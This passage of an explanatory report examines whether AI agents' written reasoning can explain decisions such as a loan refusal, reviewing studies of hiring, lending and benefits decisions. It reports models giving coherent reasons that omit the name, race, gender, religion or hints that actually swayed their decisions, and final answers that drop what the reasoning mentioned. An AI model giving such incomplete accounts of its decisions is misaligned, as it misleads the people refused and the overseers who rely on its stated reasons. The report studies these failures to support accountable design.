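Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model generally leaned towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this strict definition, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, so the better models rarely contradicted themselves in this way. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts, and that its answer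 might follow honestly from those. They consider this less likely, partly because they could detect the leaning inside the model before the reasoning began.

For an affected person, the method matters more than the rates. Each of the two answers about the river looks coherent by itself, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing them. A refused applicant receives a single explanation of the decision and has nothing to compare it with.

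### The same résumé under two names

The closest test to a real decision about a person comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told language models to act as screening agents and decide whether to interview a candidate. They gave the models 111 real IT résumés, each in several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups. Since the qualifications were the same, a consistent difference could only come from the name and pronouns.

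Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which warned of legal consequences for favouring either disadvantaged or advantaged groups. In a simple version of the task, similar to earlier studies, these instructions kept differences in the four open-weight models to about 2 percentage points or less.

Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and several paragraphs on company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's difference rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with a bare yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the measurable differences, but the differences returned when the models were told to accept only candidates in the top 10%.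 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) Across the settings, the differences reached 12 points, and wherever they appeared they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Removing names would not have been enough. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the networks of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. This preference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race probably accounts for much of it, though a college may also signal prestige or region.

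They examined the reasons the models had given in the conditions with a significant bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no response that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning turned on, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but none of the reasoning for them acknowledged race or gender.

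In one published pair of examples, the model assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams, with the pronouns she/her, and Todd Baker, with he/him. Both times it listed about twenty years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership roles, and it raised the candidate's government and military background and the résumé's dated format as weaknesses. It called Williams's core skills transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it decided that the same weaknesses might keep him out of the top tier, and it added a concern it hadn't raised for Williams, that the résumé didn't state a location.

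If Baker asked why he was rejected, the employer could tell him that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. The reason is specific, clear and consistent with his résumé. He might spend a year getting that experience, although the same model had approved an interview for an identical candidate who also lacked it. Neither Baker nor a recruiter who read only his file could learn this from the explanation.

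The study covered only one sector, two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally lacked the detailed job description a real employer would use. The instructions against discrimination may have discouraged the models from writing about race or gender at all. A single changed decision may reflect ordinary variation between runs, so the name may not have decided all 63 cases. The difference in rates across the whole set is much stronger evidence of the name's effect, and the models' reasoning gave no sign of what caused that difference.

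### One debt ratio, two conclusions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in lending. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, they had seven models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on job and university applications. They had a language model read sample applications and propose factors that might matter, rather than choosing the factors themselves. They then made two versions of each application, one with a proposed factor and one without, and counted how often the decision changed. They classed a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

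Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application, but found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

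The refused applicant in the bank's case has a ratio of 45% and might receive an explanation of this kind. The ratio would be correct and the concern reasonable, but the agent might have approved the application with the same ratio if a detail in the file unrelated to credit had been different.

However, the effect was small, and most decisions did not change. When a factor influenced one model's decisions without being mentioned, the other models had usually named it in their own reasoning, which accounts for 83% of the remaining results for those factors. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. English proficiency, another hidden factor they found, might be a legitimate consideration for some jobs, but an applicant would still need to know that it affected the decision.

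### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning argue that it is more reliable when a model cannot reach its answer without intermediate steps, because those steps then have to carry real information. Similarly, someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper depends on what they have written, while someone multiplying 7 by 8 could write anything without affecting the result. Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025, arguing that when models need the intermediate steps, they struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who monitors their reasoning.

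Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They took a model's correct multi-step answers, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the text had mattered, but if it still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the outcome.

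Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error more often on harder tasks, in 3.9% of cases on school-level maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. These tasks differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu also inserted the same type of error, a changed number, into harder arithmetic. The model followed it in 64.5% of cases. Errors placed early in the reasoning did more damage than late ones.

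Human reviewers found that the automatic scoring had overstated the effect for hard reasoning. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their rate for hard reasoning was still higher than their rates for knowledge (15%) and maths (zero). The models were also far smaller than those a bank would probably use, and the one trained specifically for reasoning followed errors much less often than the other two.

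In the loan case, the argument applies better to some parts of the run than to others. To work out 900 euros of debt payments from months of bank statements, the agent probably needs to list the individual payments, and an error in the list would carry through to the total. Comparing 45% with 40% is so easy that the sentence about it may have no effect on the decision, even though it is correct. A model may be unable to reach the one right answer to a maths problem without written working, but it can make a respectable case for either accepting or rejecting an excuse, so the final judgement about the hospital letter does not depend on the reasoning in the same way. Karvonen and Marks draw a similar distinction to explain why their models' reasons were so uninformative. They argue that when a model screens a résumé, it can easily justify its conclusion afterwards.

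Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even reasoning the model needs may be incomplete. The agent might need its list of payments to work out the total and still treat the applicant more harshly because of a name that isn't in the list.

The defenders are also mostly concerned with monitoring, which requires less than an explanation does. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help an overseer detect bad behaviour even if it does not match the model's internal computation. A bank that reads the reasoning from thousands of runs might find a few in which the agent treats family transfers as loans. This would be useful even if the reasoning omitted the same mistake in other runs. But the applicant has only one run, and catching errors in other runs does not help them.

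### Which of the stated reasons mattered

Even if the agent's text mentioned everything that influenced its decision, the applicant would still need to know which reason counted most, and American law requires the lender to identify the principal reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a reader can identify them from the text.

Researchers split a model's reasoning into steps. From each step, they had the model complete the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it produced a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points in that share. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the position of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on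 the share, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

Such steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the main model tested. The readers were other language models, and even the best scored only about a ninth of what noise in the data allowed on a measure combining precision and completeness. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. Of the 0.5% of steps these models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. The study did not test human readers, who might do better or worse, and most of the problems were mathematical.

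A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues tested a kind of judgement closer to a lender's. They gave a model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint in 95% of cases. In most of the responses with a hint, the hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning started.

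This measure can miss steps that a decision depends on. If the loan agent calculates the 45% in almost every attempt, that step changes no probabilities and scores close to zero, although the refusal may depend on the result. A low score therefore does not prove that a reason was irrelevant, but it does mean that the length or prominence of a passage in the agent's text is weak evidence of its importance. An applicant who reads a paragraph about the hospital letter and half a line about the debts might get the wrong idea of what decided the case.

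### Reasoning that the bank never sees

Many reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and a final answer addressed to the user. The answer usually includes a short justification, which a bank might copy into its letter. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts across the twelve open-weight models, using 10,506 responses in which the model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested.

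| Where the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a hint that the reasoning mentioned. This happened in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of whose 819 answers mentioned a hint. Young counted keywords such as "professor" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in a long text than in a short one, so the true gap may be smaller. It is still large enough to make the final answer a poor substitute for the reasoning.

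A bank that rents its model may be unable to read the model's full reasoning, because commercial providers often return only a summary or withhold the reasoning altogether. If the summary doesn't mention the hospital letter, the bank cannot tell whether the model ignored the letter or the letter was left out of the summary. Young's figures come from models whose full reasoning anyone can read, so they do not measure how much these summaries omit. If the bank bases its explanation on a summary, the applicant gets a shortened version of reasoning that may already have been incomplete.

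### What the bank may and may not claim

The bank can truthfully state what the agent wrote before refusing the loan, and it can check every factual statement in that text. If the agent listed the transfer to the applicant's sister among the loan repayments, a loan officer can find the mistake by reading the reasoning. The bank should investigate errors like this, even though they may turn out not to have affected the result.

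If the agent's reasoning does not mention the applicant's name, religion or style of writing, the bank may not claim on that basis that they had no influence. In the hiring study, the reasoning did not mention race or gender in the conditions where they affected the outcome. The bank also may not present the reasons in the text as a complete list, or call one of them the principal reason just because the agent put it first.

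The agent's written reasoning is equally weak support for advice. In its note on the letter, the agent excuses only two of the three missed payments. The written policy allows one missed payment, but the agent may have counted the remaining one against the applicant anyway, so the applicant cannot conclude from "above the 40% limit" that lower debts would secure the loan. To find out, the bank would have to rerun the application with the facts changed.

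If the agent has approved other applicants at 45% because of mitigating circumstances, the bank's limit alone does not explain why the agent refused this one. In that case, the agent's reasoning matters even though the bank's policy calls for a refusal at 45%.

Based on the reasoning alone, the bank could therefore write: "Before refusing your application, our system recorded that your debt payments were 45% of your income and that your hospital stay explained two of your three missed payments. We have checked these figures against your bank statements." It could not add that no other information affected the decision.

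## Designing the decision steps so that they produce reasons

A bank that is still building its agent can arrange the steps so that making a decision also produces the reasons for it. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ in how much of the work they leave to the language model, and that part remains as hard to explain as before.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What is guaranteed | What stays opaque |
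|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason before verdict | The whole file | A short rationale or reason code, then the verdict | A reason exists and comes first | Whether the verdict depended on it |
| Extraction, then rules | The documents | A list of facts, then the rules that fired | The verdict follows from the facts and rules | How the model read each fact |
| Weighed arguments | The policy and the file | Arguments with scores, then a total | The total follows from the scores | Why the model chose those arguments and scores |
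| Computed tables | A description of the case | Ratings in a table, then a calculated result | The result follows from the ratings | Why the model gave each rating |
| Joint training | The whole file | Reasoning, explanation and verdict | The explanation comes before the verdict | Whether the verdict depended on it |

### A required reason before the verdict

The smallest change is to the prompt. The bank tells the model to give a reason before it writes "approve" or "refuse", either in two or three sentences or by picking a code, such as "debt payments too high", from a fixed list. Because the reason comes first, it can at least affect the decision.

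*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requiring a model to explain before it decides makes its decisions fairer. The researchers had a language model write an anonymous résumé for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore, and made 40 versions of each résumé. The versions differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end, which suggested that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Eighteen models chose between each version and the plain original, and also scored every résumé from 1 to 100. The models did both tasks with two prompts, one asking only for the result and the other asking for a short explanation first.

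On average, the explanation did not reduce bias. In the direct choices, the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.072 with one. In the scoring task, it rose from 0.063 to 0.072. Some models improved and others got worse, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. The study therefore does not establish that explanations increase bias, but an employer cannot rely on them to reduce it. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, and a few, such as a robotics club, might reasonably interest an employer.

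Reason codes have an advantage over free text because a program can check them. If the model picks "debt payments too high", software can calculate the ratio and reject the code if the figure is under 40%. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a similar check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The check compares the reasons that agencies gave in contested cases with an encoded version of the eligibility rules.

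This kind of check catches a reason that could not support the refusal, but it misses one that could have supported it and played no part in the decision. In the loan case, the codes for high debts and for missed payments would both pass, whichever one the model relied on, and even if the deciding factor was the applicant's name. A list of codes is also unlikely to include a reason as specific as counting a transfer to the applicant's sister as a loan repayment.

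### Extraction followed by written rules

The bank can instead have a rules engine make the decision. The model reads the documents and fills in a form with fixed fields, and the engine applies the policy to the form. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call this arrangement "Model as Sensor". For every fact, the model must supply the field, the value and a word-for-word quotation. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the document, and a rule accepts the fact only if it does and that type of document can establish that type of fact. If the model reports nothing for a field, the engine treats the fact as unknown rather than assuming the answer is no.

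Suppose the bank builds its loan system this way and has the model look for missed payments on the bank statements, without asking the credit bureau.

| Field | Model's value | Quotation found on the statements | What the quotation does not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income | 2,000 euros | "Salary 2,000.00" | Whether the salary is permanent |
| Monthly debt payments | 900 euros in total | "Standing order 100.00", among others | Whether this order repays a loan |
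| Missed payments | 3 | "Direct debit returned", three times | Whether each was a loan instalment, and whether the applicant paid it days later |

With these values both rules fire, and the bank can explain that step exactly, as it could with the original rules engine. But "three missed payments" is now a model's reading of three lines on a statement. If two of those lines were gym fees, the customer missed only one payment and Rule 2 should not have fired. The transfer to the sister also passes the check, because the standing order is on the statement. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible but wrong value can pass every check, and recommend a second reader or a cross-check, such as comparing the value with the credit bureau's count of missed payments.

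Small error rates add up across a form. Suppose it has ten fields, the model gets each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent. The share of files with no error is then

0.97 × 0.97 × … × 0.97 (ten times) = 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

About one file in four therefore contains at least one wrong fact. If the model got each field right 99% of the time, 90% of files would have no errors. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% accuracy per field.

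If errors are not independent, the same 3% error rate per field could leave as few as 70% of files clean, if no file contained more than one error, or as many as 97%, if all the errors fell in the same files. A badly scanned statement probably causes several errors, which would leave more of the other files clean. However, the MortarBench test of mortgage paperwork found that models tend to repeat an error on the same question, so the files with errors may belong to people who have something in common, such as regular transfers to relatives.

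Many errors do not change the outcome. If the model misread the income as 1,950 euros, the ratio would be 46% and the bank would still refuse. But the explanation would contain a false figure, which the applicant could spot even though the rules engine could not.

### Tests on benefits, tax and credit rules

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test on benefits rules, though the models it used are now old. The researchers collected the plain-English requirements of 82 benefit programmes in New York City and had GPT-4o turn each programme's requirements into a short computer program. When the computer program lacked a fact, a language model asked a simulated applicant for it and converted the answer into one of the permitted values. This system scored 55.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong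 approvals and missed ones, compared with 35.7 for GPT-4o when it reasoned through the requirements in text.

Neither score would be good enough for real benefits decisions. With both methods, models overlooked unusual cases, such as children who live with parents who do not claim them as tax dependants. The trace shows exactly which line of code turned someone down, but that line may misstate the requirement because GPT-4o wrote the rules too. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which describes experiments with American food and health benefits, found that models convert policy into code more successfully when the policy's logic is simple, and it advises that people review the result. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, avoided the problem by using benefits rules translated by hand and using GPT-4 only to extract facts such as age, income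 and savings.

Tax law shows that the difficulty lies in translating rules and cases into a logic program. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses a set of cases under nine sections of the American tax code. People had already translated every rule and case, and the software solves the translated cases trivially. Errors can enter only through the translation, so a bank or benefits office has to check the translation.

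*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype, developed with a connection to Erste Bank, that extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications against them. On 11 real applications with known policy exceptions, the prototype found most of the exceptions and some problems that human reviewers had missed. It also raised false alarms, and Voboril presents it as support for reviewers. The sample is small, and detecting breaches for a reviewer is an easier task than refusing a consumer because of them.

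Adding a rules engine does not always make decisions more accurate. Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that applied the rules in its prompt with a hybrid that added a rules engine. In interviews of up to 48 questions, the model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs and the hybrid in all 60. At 96 questions, the model alone was right in only 31 of 60 runs, while the hybrid made no errors. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the strongest models made no mistakes on the English-language requirement for British citizenship, although the smaller GPT-5-nano scored only 48.8%. That requirement is fairly simple, however, and the study's subtitle refers to failures on chains of exceptions.

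When the facts are clear, a bank with two credit limits would therefore gain a trace from the rules engine but little accuracy. The engine improves accuracy more when the task is to add up a long list, as the loan agent does when it totals the debt payments. When Handschuh and colleagues asked for complete lists from 100 agreements, a model working alone at low effort got none of six exactly right, whereas the hybrid answered all ten of its questions correctly. The quotation check can also reduce accuracy. With a small open model that quoted badly, it rejected correct values, and accuracy fell from 60% to 45%. Most of these measurements come from synthetic cases, one family of models and the researchers' own engine.

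### Arguments that a formula weighs

A list of facts represents the hospital letter poorly, because the letter is a reason to give less weight to another reason. The field of computational argumentation represents such relations directly, as arguments that attack or support one another. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue that this approach suits law because legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold until a stronger consideration defeats them. Their case is theoretical, and they list testing in courts as future work.

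Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval on this idea. A language model writes the arguments and gives each a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength, and a fixed formula calculates the result. Applied to the loan, with invented scores, the arguments might be:

- for approval, the salary arrives regularly (0.5)
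- against approval, debt payments exceed 40% of income (0.6)
- against approval, the applicant missed three payments (0.5)
- against the argument from missed payments, a hospital stay explains two of them (0.8)

An attack weakens the argument it targets in proportion to the attack's strength. The letter reduces the strength of the missed-payments argument from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The formula combines the two arguments against approval as 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.64. Approval starts at a neutral 0.5. The case against it is 0.14 stronger than the case for it, which lowers approval to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.43. If the bank approves only at 0.5 or above, it refuses the loan. Without the letter the result would have been 0.35, so the letter helped the applicant, but not enough to get the loan approved.

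This explanation accurately describes the calculation, including how much each argument contributed. But the outcome depends on the score of 0.6 for the debts. With a score of 0.4, the same formula gives 0.52 and the bank approves. The model produced the 0.6 in response to a prompt for a score, and the formula doesn't explain why the score was 0.6.

ArgEval reduces this problem by creating the arguments and their scores in advance, from policy documents. When a case arrives, the model only extracts its facts, and software removes the arguments that do not apply. The argument about a high debt ratio then has the same score, 0.6, for every applicant it applies to. In the earlier systems that Dejl and colleagues used for comparison, the model writes and scores the arguments after seeing the case, so an applicant's name could affect the scores.

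Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for brain tumours, with 360 invented patients and nine treatments each. One version matched the reference recommendations in 88.2% of cases, slightly more often than the same model did when answering directly (86.3%). Another version, with a different model and settings, matched them in 44.3%. A badly built set of arguments affects every later case, so a bank would have to test its own set thoroughly before using it.

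People can also control the arguments more closely. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a user describes a new argument in plain English and the model translates it into a formal statement. The argument takes effect only after the user has seen and accepted that exact statement. A credit committee could approve the bank's arguments this way. However, a score of 0.6 is harder to approve than a limit of 40%, because the score has no meaning outside the formula.

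### Tables that a program evaluates

Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, had models fill in the tables of established planning methods, such as the pay-off tables of game theory, and evaluated the tables with ordinary programs. Their main experiment concerned logistics. Models proposed the factors that matter in a transport system and then rated how strongly each factor affects every other, from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a small change has a large effect), and in which direction. A program added up the rows and columns and assigned each factor one of four roles. For example, a factor is "active" if it strongly affects the others but is little affected by them.

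Anyone can recalculate the roles from the table and trace them to single ratings, but the ratings themselves can't be checked this way. Over 100 runs, the factors matched those of an earlier human study 55.5% of the time on average, or 62.9% for the factors most closely related to transport. The program gave matching factors the same role as the human study in 57% of cases. Disagreement with one human study shows how much the result depends on what the models put in the table, though it does not prove the models wrong. Pehlke and Jansen say they do not aim to make the model's internal computations transparent.

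In the loan case, the model might rate from 0 to 3 how well the hospital stay explains each missed payment, and a program might ignore every payment rated 2 or more. The applicant could then see that the March payment got a 1 and ask why. That is a better question than "why was I refused?", but the bank's best source for an answer is the model's own text.

### Training the explanation and the decision together

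In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on American mortgage applications from 2024. For each application, the model had to write its reasoning, then a short explanation, then "Approved" or "Denied". In the main stage of training, it earned a reward whenever its decision matched the lender's. The reward applied to the whole text, so explanations that tended to lead to matching decisions became more likely. A further stage adjusted the tone of letters to applicants by rewarding easy-to-read sentences and polite phrases such as "thank you".

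The trained model matched the lenders' decisions in 84.5% of cases when it wrote for loan officers and 82.5% when it wrote for applicants. Its F1 scores were 0.897 and 0.893, compared with 0.730 and 0.771 for GPT-5. These scores look less impressive given that lenders approved about 75% of the applications in the data. If the test cases had the same share of approvals, a program that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of about 0.86.

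None of these rewards measures faithfulness. The first depends only on the decision and the second only on style, so a false explanation that precedes a correct decision earns the full reward. An earlier training stage may also have encouraged explanations that fit a known result. The researchers used GPT-5 to write sample explanations, and when its decision differed from the lender's, they asked it to find its mistake and answer again. Because only two decisions were possible, this request revealed the right one.

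Cheng and colleagues wanted the decision to stay the same for both audiences. But the two versions' accuracy differed by two percentage points on the same cases, so their decisions must have differed in at least 2% of them. If a bank generated the officer's note and the applicant's letter separately, it could send reasons for a refusal to someone whose loan the officer's version had approved. To prevent this, the bank would have to settle the decision first and generate the letter from it, which gives up the order that the training was meant to establish.

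Three experienced loan professionals each compared the trained and untrained models' explanations on ten applications, and 108 online participants compared the models' letters to applicants. Both groups preferred the trained model's text. However, they judged it against a summary of the file and could not tell whether the stated reasons had produced the decision. Their ratings are therefore evidence only that the explanations are plausible, which was the aim of the training.

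### Keeping discretion in one step

Extraction followed by rules gives the bank the most exact explanation, but it removes the discretion the bank wanted an agent for. The form has no field for the hospital letter, so the engine counts three missed payments and rejects the application, as it would for someone who forgot to pay. The bank could add a field for illness and a rule that excuses payments missed in hospital, but rules cover only the circumstances that someone foresaw, and the next applicant may write about a flood or an employer who paid wages late.

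The bank can keep its discretion by confining it to one labelled step. Handschuh and colleagues describe a related pattern, "Division by Competence", in which rules decide whatever they can and a model or a person decides only the points that remain open or in conflict. They advise against using the model's own confidence to identify those points. They have not yet measured how well the pattern works.

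In the loan case, the system would work as follows.

1. The model extracts the income, the debt payments and the dates of the missed payments.
2. A step labelled "mitigating circumstances" receives only those dates and the letter. For each missed payment, the model answers "excused", "not excused" or "unclear" and gives a reason. Unclear cases go to a loan officer.
3. The rules engine counts the payments that remain and applies the two limits.

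Suppose the model excuses two of the three missed payments because the applicant was in hospital when they fell due. One missed payment remains, so only Rule 1 fires. The bank can now say that it refused the loan because of the debts and that the remaining missed payment made no difference. It could not say this from the free-form agent's reasoning, which left open whether the third payment had counted. If an officer later removes the transfer to the sister from the debts, Rule 1 no longer fires either.

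The model's stated reason for excusing a payment may still be unfaithful, like any other written reasoning. But the labelled step never receives the bank statements or the debt ratio, so they cannot directly influence its answer. If the bank removes the applicant's name from the letter, the name cannot directly influence the answer either, though the letter's style still can. The label also shows where health data enters the decision, which will matter when the new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using it.

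The model will still use some discretion outside the labelled step. During extraction, it also judges whether a returned gym payment is a "missed payment" or a transfer to a relative is a debt. The step can also be too narrow. An applicant whose largest loan ends next month has a good argument about the debt ratio, but this design considers excuses only for missed payments. The bank would need to let the model consider arguments about the debt ratio too, or send such applicants to an officer.

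For loans and benefits, where written rules already settle most questions, these drawbacks seem worth accepting for an exact account of everything outside the labelled step. Hiring is harder. Software can extract a candidate's years of experience, but few employers have a written rule for whether skills from a government job will transfer to a technology company. Most of the decision would therefore happen inside the labelled step, and the candidate would learn little more than they would from an ordinary agent.

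## Recording a decision so that it can be explained later

The applicant may ask for an explanation months after the refusal, and the bank can give one only from what it has kept. A decision record is the stored set of inputs, versions, steps and outputs from which the bank can reconstruct one run of the agent. The bank has to choose what to record before the agent handles its first application, because much of the material exists only while the agent is running.

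### A decision record for the refused loan

The record below covers the loan agent's five-step run, with invented dates, version numbers and individual payments.

| Item | Entry for this run | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's model, version of 3 August 2026 | Has the supplier changed the model since? |
| Prompt | Bank's instructions, version 12, in full | What did the bank tell the agent to consider? |
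| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 | How much could chance have affected the output? |
| Policy in force | Lending policy of 1 July 2026, in full | Which rules applied on that day? |
| Thresholds | Debt limit 40%; two missed payments; loans over 10,000 euros go to an officer | Why did no officer see the case? |
| Documents | Copies of the bank statements and the hospital letter | What did the agent have in front of it? |
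| Extracted figures | Income 2,000 euros; debts 900 euros (car loan 420, personal loan 380, standing order 100) | Which payments counted as debt? |
| Tool call and reply | Query to the credit bureau with name and date of birth; reply: missed payments in January, February and March | Did a wrong figure come from the bureau or the agent? |
| Written reasoning | The agent's full text, including "The hospital stay explains two of the three missed payments" | What did the agent write about the letter? |
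| Output | "Refuse", 14 September 2026, 10:42 | What did the agent decide, and when? |
| Later processing | Software added the reason code "debt payments too high" and chose a standard letter | Did the stated reason come from the agent? |
| Human involvement | None before the letter went out | Did software make the decision alone? |

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one.

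The bank should store copies of documents and replies rather than links, because the source may change later. If the credit bureau corrects its file in October to show only one missed payment, a new query would make it look as if the agent had misread the September reply. For this applicant, the most useful entry is the breakdown of the 900 euros, since it shows that the 100-euro standing order to the sister was counted as debt.

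*From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie's opinion piece on privacy in agents, recommends recording the following details of each tool call: the tool, the fields exchanged, the purpose and legal basis, the region the data went to and the outcome. It also recommends recording a short chain that shows which steps depended on which. In the loan record, the chain would connect the 45% to the agent's reading of the bank statements.

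If an officer had reviewed the case, a ticked "reviewed" box would show very little about the review. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what counts as evidence of human oversight under the AI Act: the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and where they can refer a case. The bank should also record what the officer saw and changed, because the applicant's rights under the GDPR may depend on whether the review was genuine. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI share. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight, which such a log does not capture.

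### The same case with only the input and output

Many organisations record far less. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing. For the loan, such a log might contain two entries:

- **Input:** application for 6,000 euros, with bank statements and a letter attached
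- **Output:** refused, 14 September 2026, 10:42

From this log alone, the bank can no longer answer the following questions:

- What total did the agent calculate for the debts, and did it include the transfer to the sister?
- What did the credit bureau reply?
- Did the agent accept the hospital letter for any of the missed payments?
- Which model and prompt produced the refusal?
- Which policy limits were in force?
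- Did the reason in the refusal letter come from the agent or from software that ran afterwards?
- Did anyone at the bank consider the case first?

The bank's archive should hold the old lending policy, and the bureau may have kept its reply. But the bank cannot recover the agent's written reasoning, because a second run would generate new text and might reach a different result.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

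A complete record of a decision is too long and technical to serve as an explanation. In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues proposed the Minimal Explanation Packet, a format that connects the record to an explanation. It contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how far someone can rely on it.

For a scoring model, the packet might contain SHAP scores, the input with the model's prediction, and a measure of how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. For an agent, the explanation is a trace that connects each reasoning step to the action that followed. The evidence includes the request, every tool call and reply, and the agent's notes and plans as they changed. The packet also marks specific faults, such as using the wrong tool, and records whether a repeated run gives a consistent result.

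In the loan case, the packet's explanation might state that the agent found a debt ratio of 45% and excused two missed payments. Each claim would point to the relevant bank statement, letter or reply. Chaduvula and colleagues also recommend flagging any difference between what an agent wrote and what it did. If the agent wrote "three missed payments" after the bureau had reported two, the packet should show the mismatch.

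Chaduvula and colleagues tested the fault marks on two sets of tasks, one of them the airline tasks described earlier. GPT-5 assigned the marks from the logs without seeing the outcomes. In the airline tasks, runs failed more often when the agent lost track of the facts, but faulty tool calls appeared in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones. The researchers suggest that many of these faults were minor and that agents could recover from them. A mark in the loan record would therefore give the bank a reason to look at a step, but it would not show that the step changed the decision.

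The tasks in AssistantBench, the other set, require an agent to gather information from websites. The agent completed only two of the 33 tasks. It chose a tool poorly in 48% of the failed runs and in neither successful one. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such mistakes are decisive, but two successes are too few to support that. If the same number of runs had been picked at random from the 33, both successful runs would have been left out about 29% of the time. The airline figures are also inconsistent, since the percentages imply 31 successful runs, while the paper's overall count is 28.

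The paper reports no results for repeated runs, and it did not test whether people understood a decision better with a packet than without one. Its method also depends on the bank having kept complete logs of the decision.

### Audit trails and linked hashes

A decision record shows that the agent used version 12 of the prompt, but not who approved that version or what it replaced. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a second kind of record, an audit trail that lists, in order, the changes to a system and the decisions people made about it, from choosing the model to operating the system.

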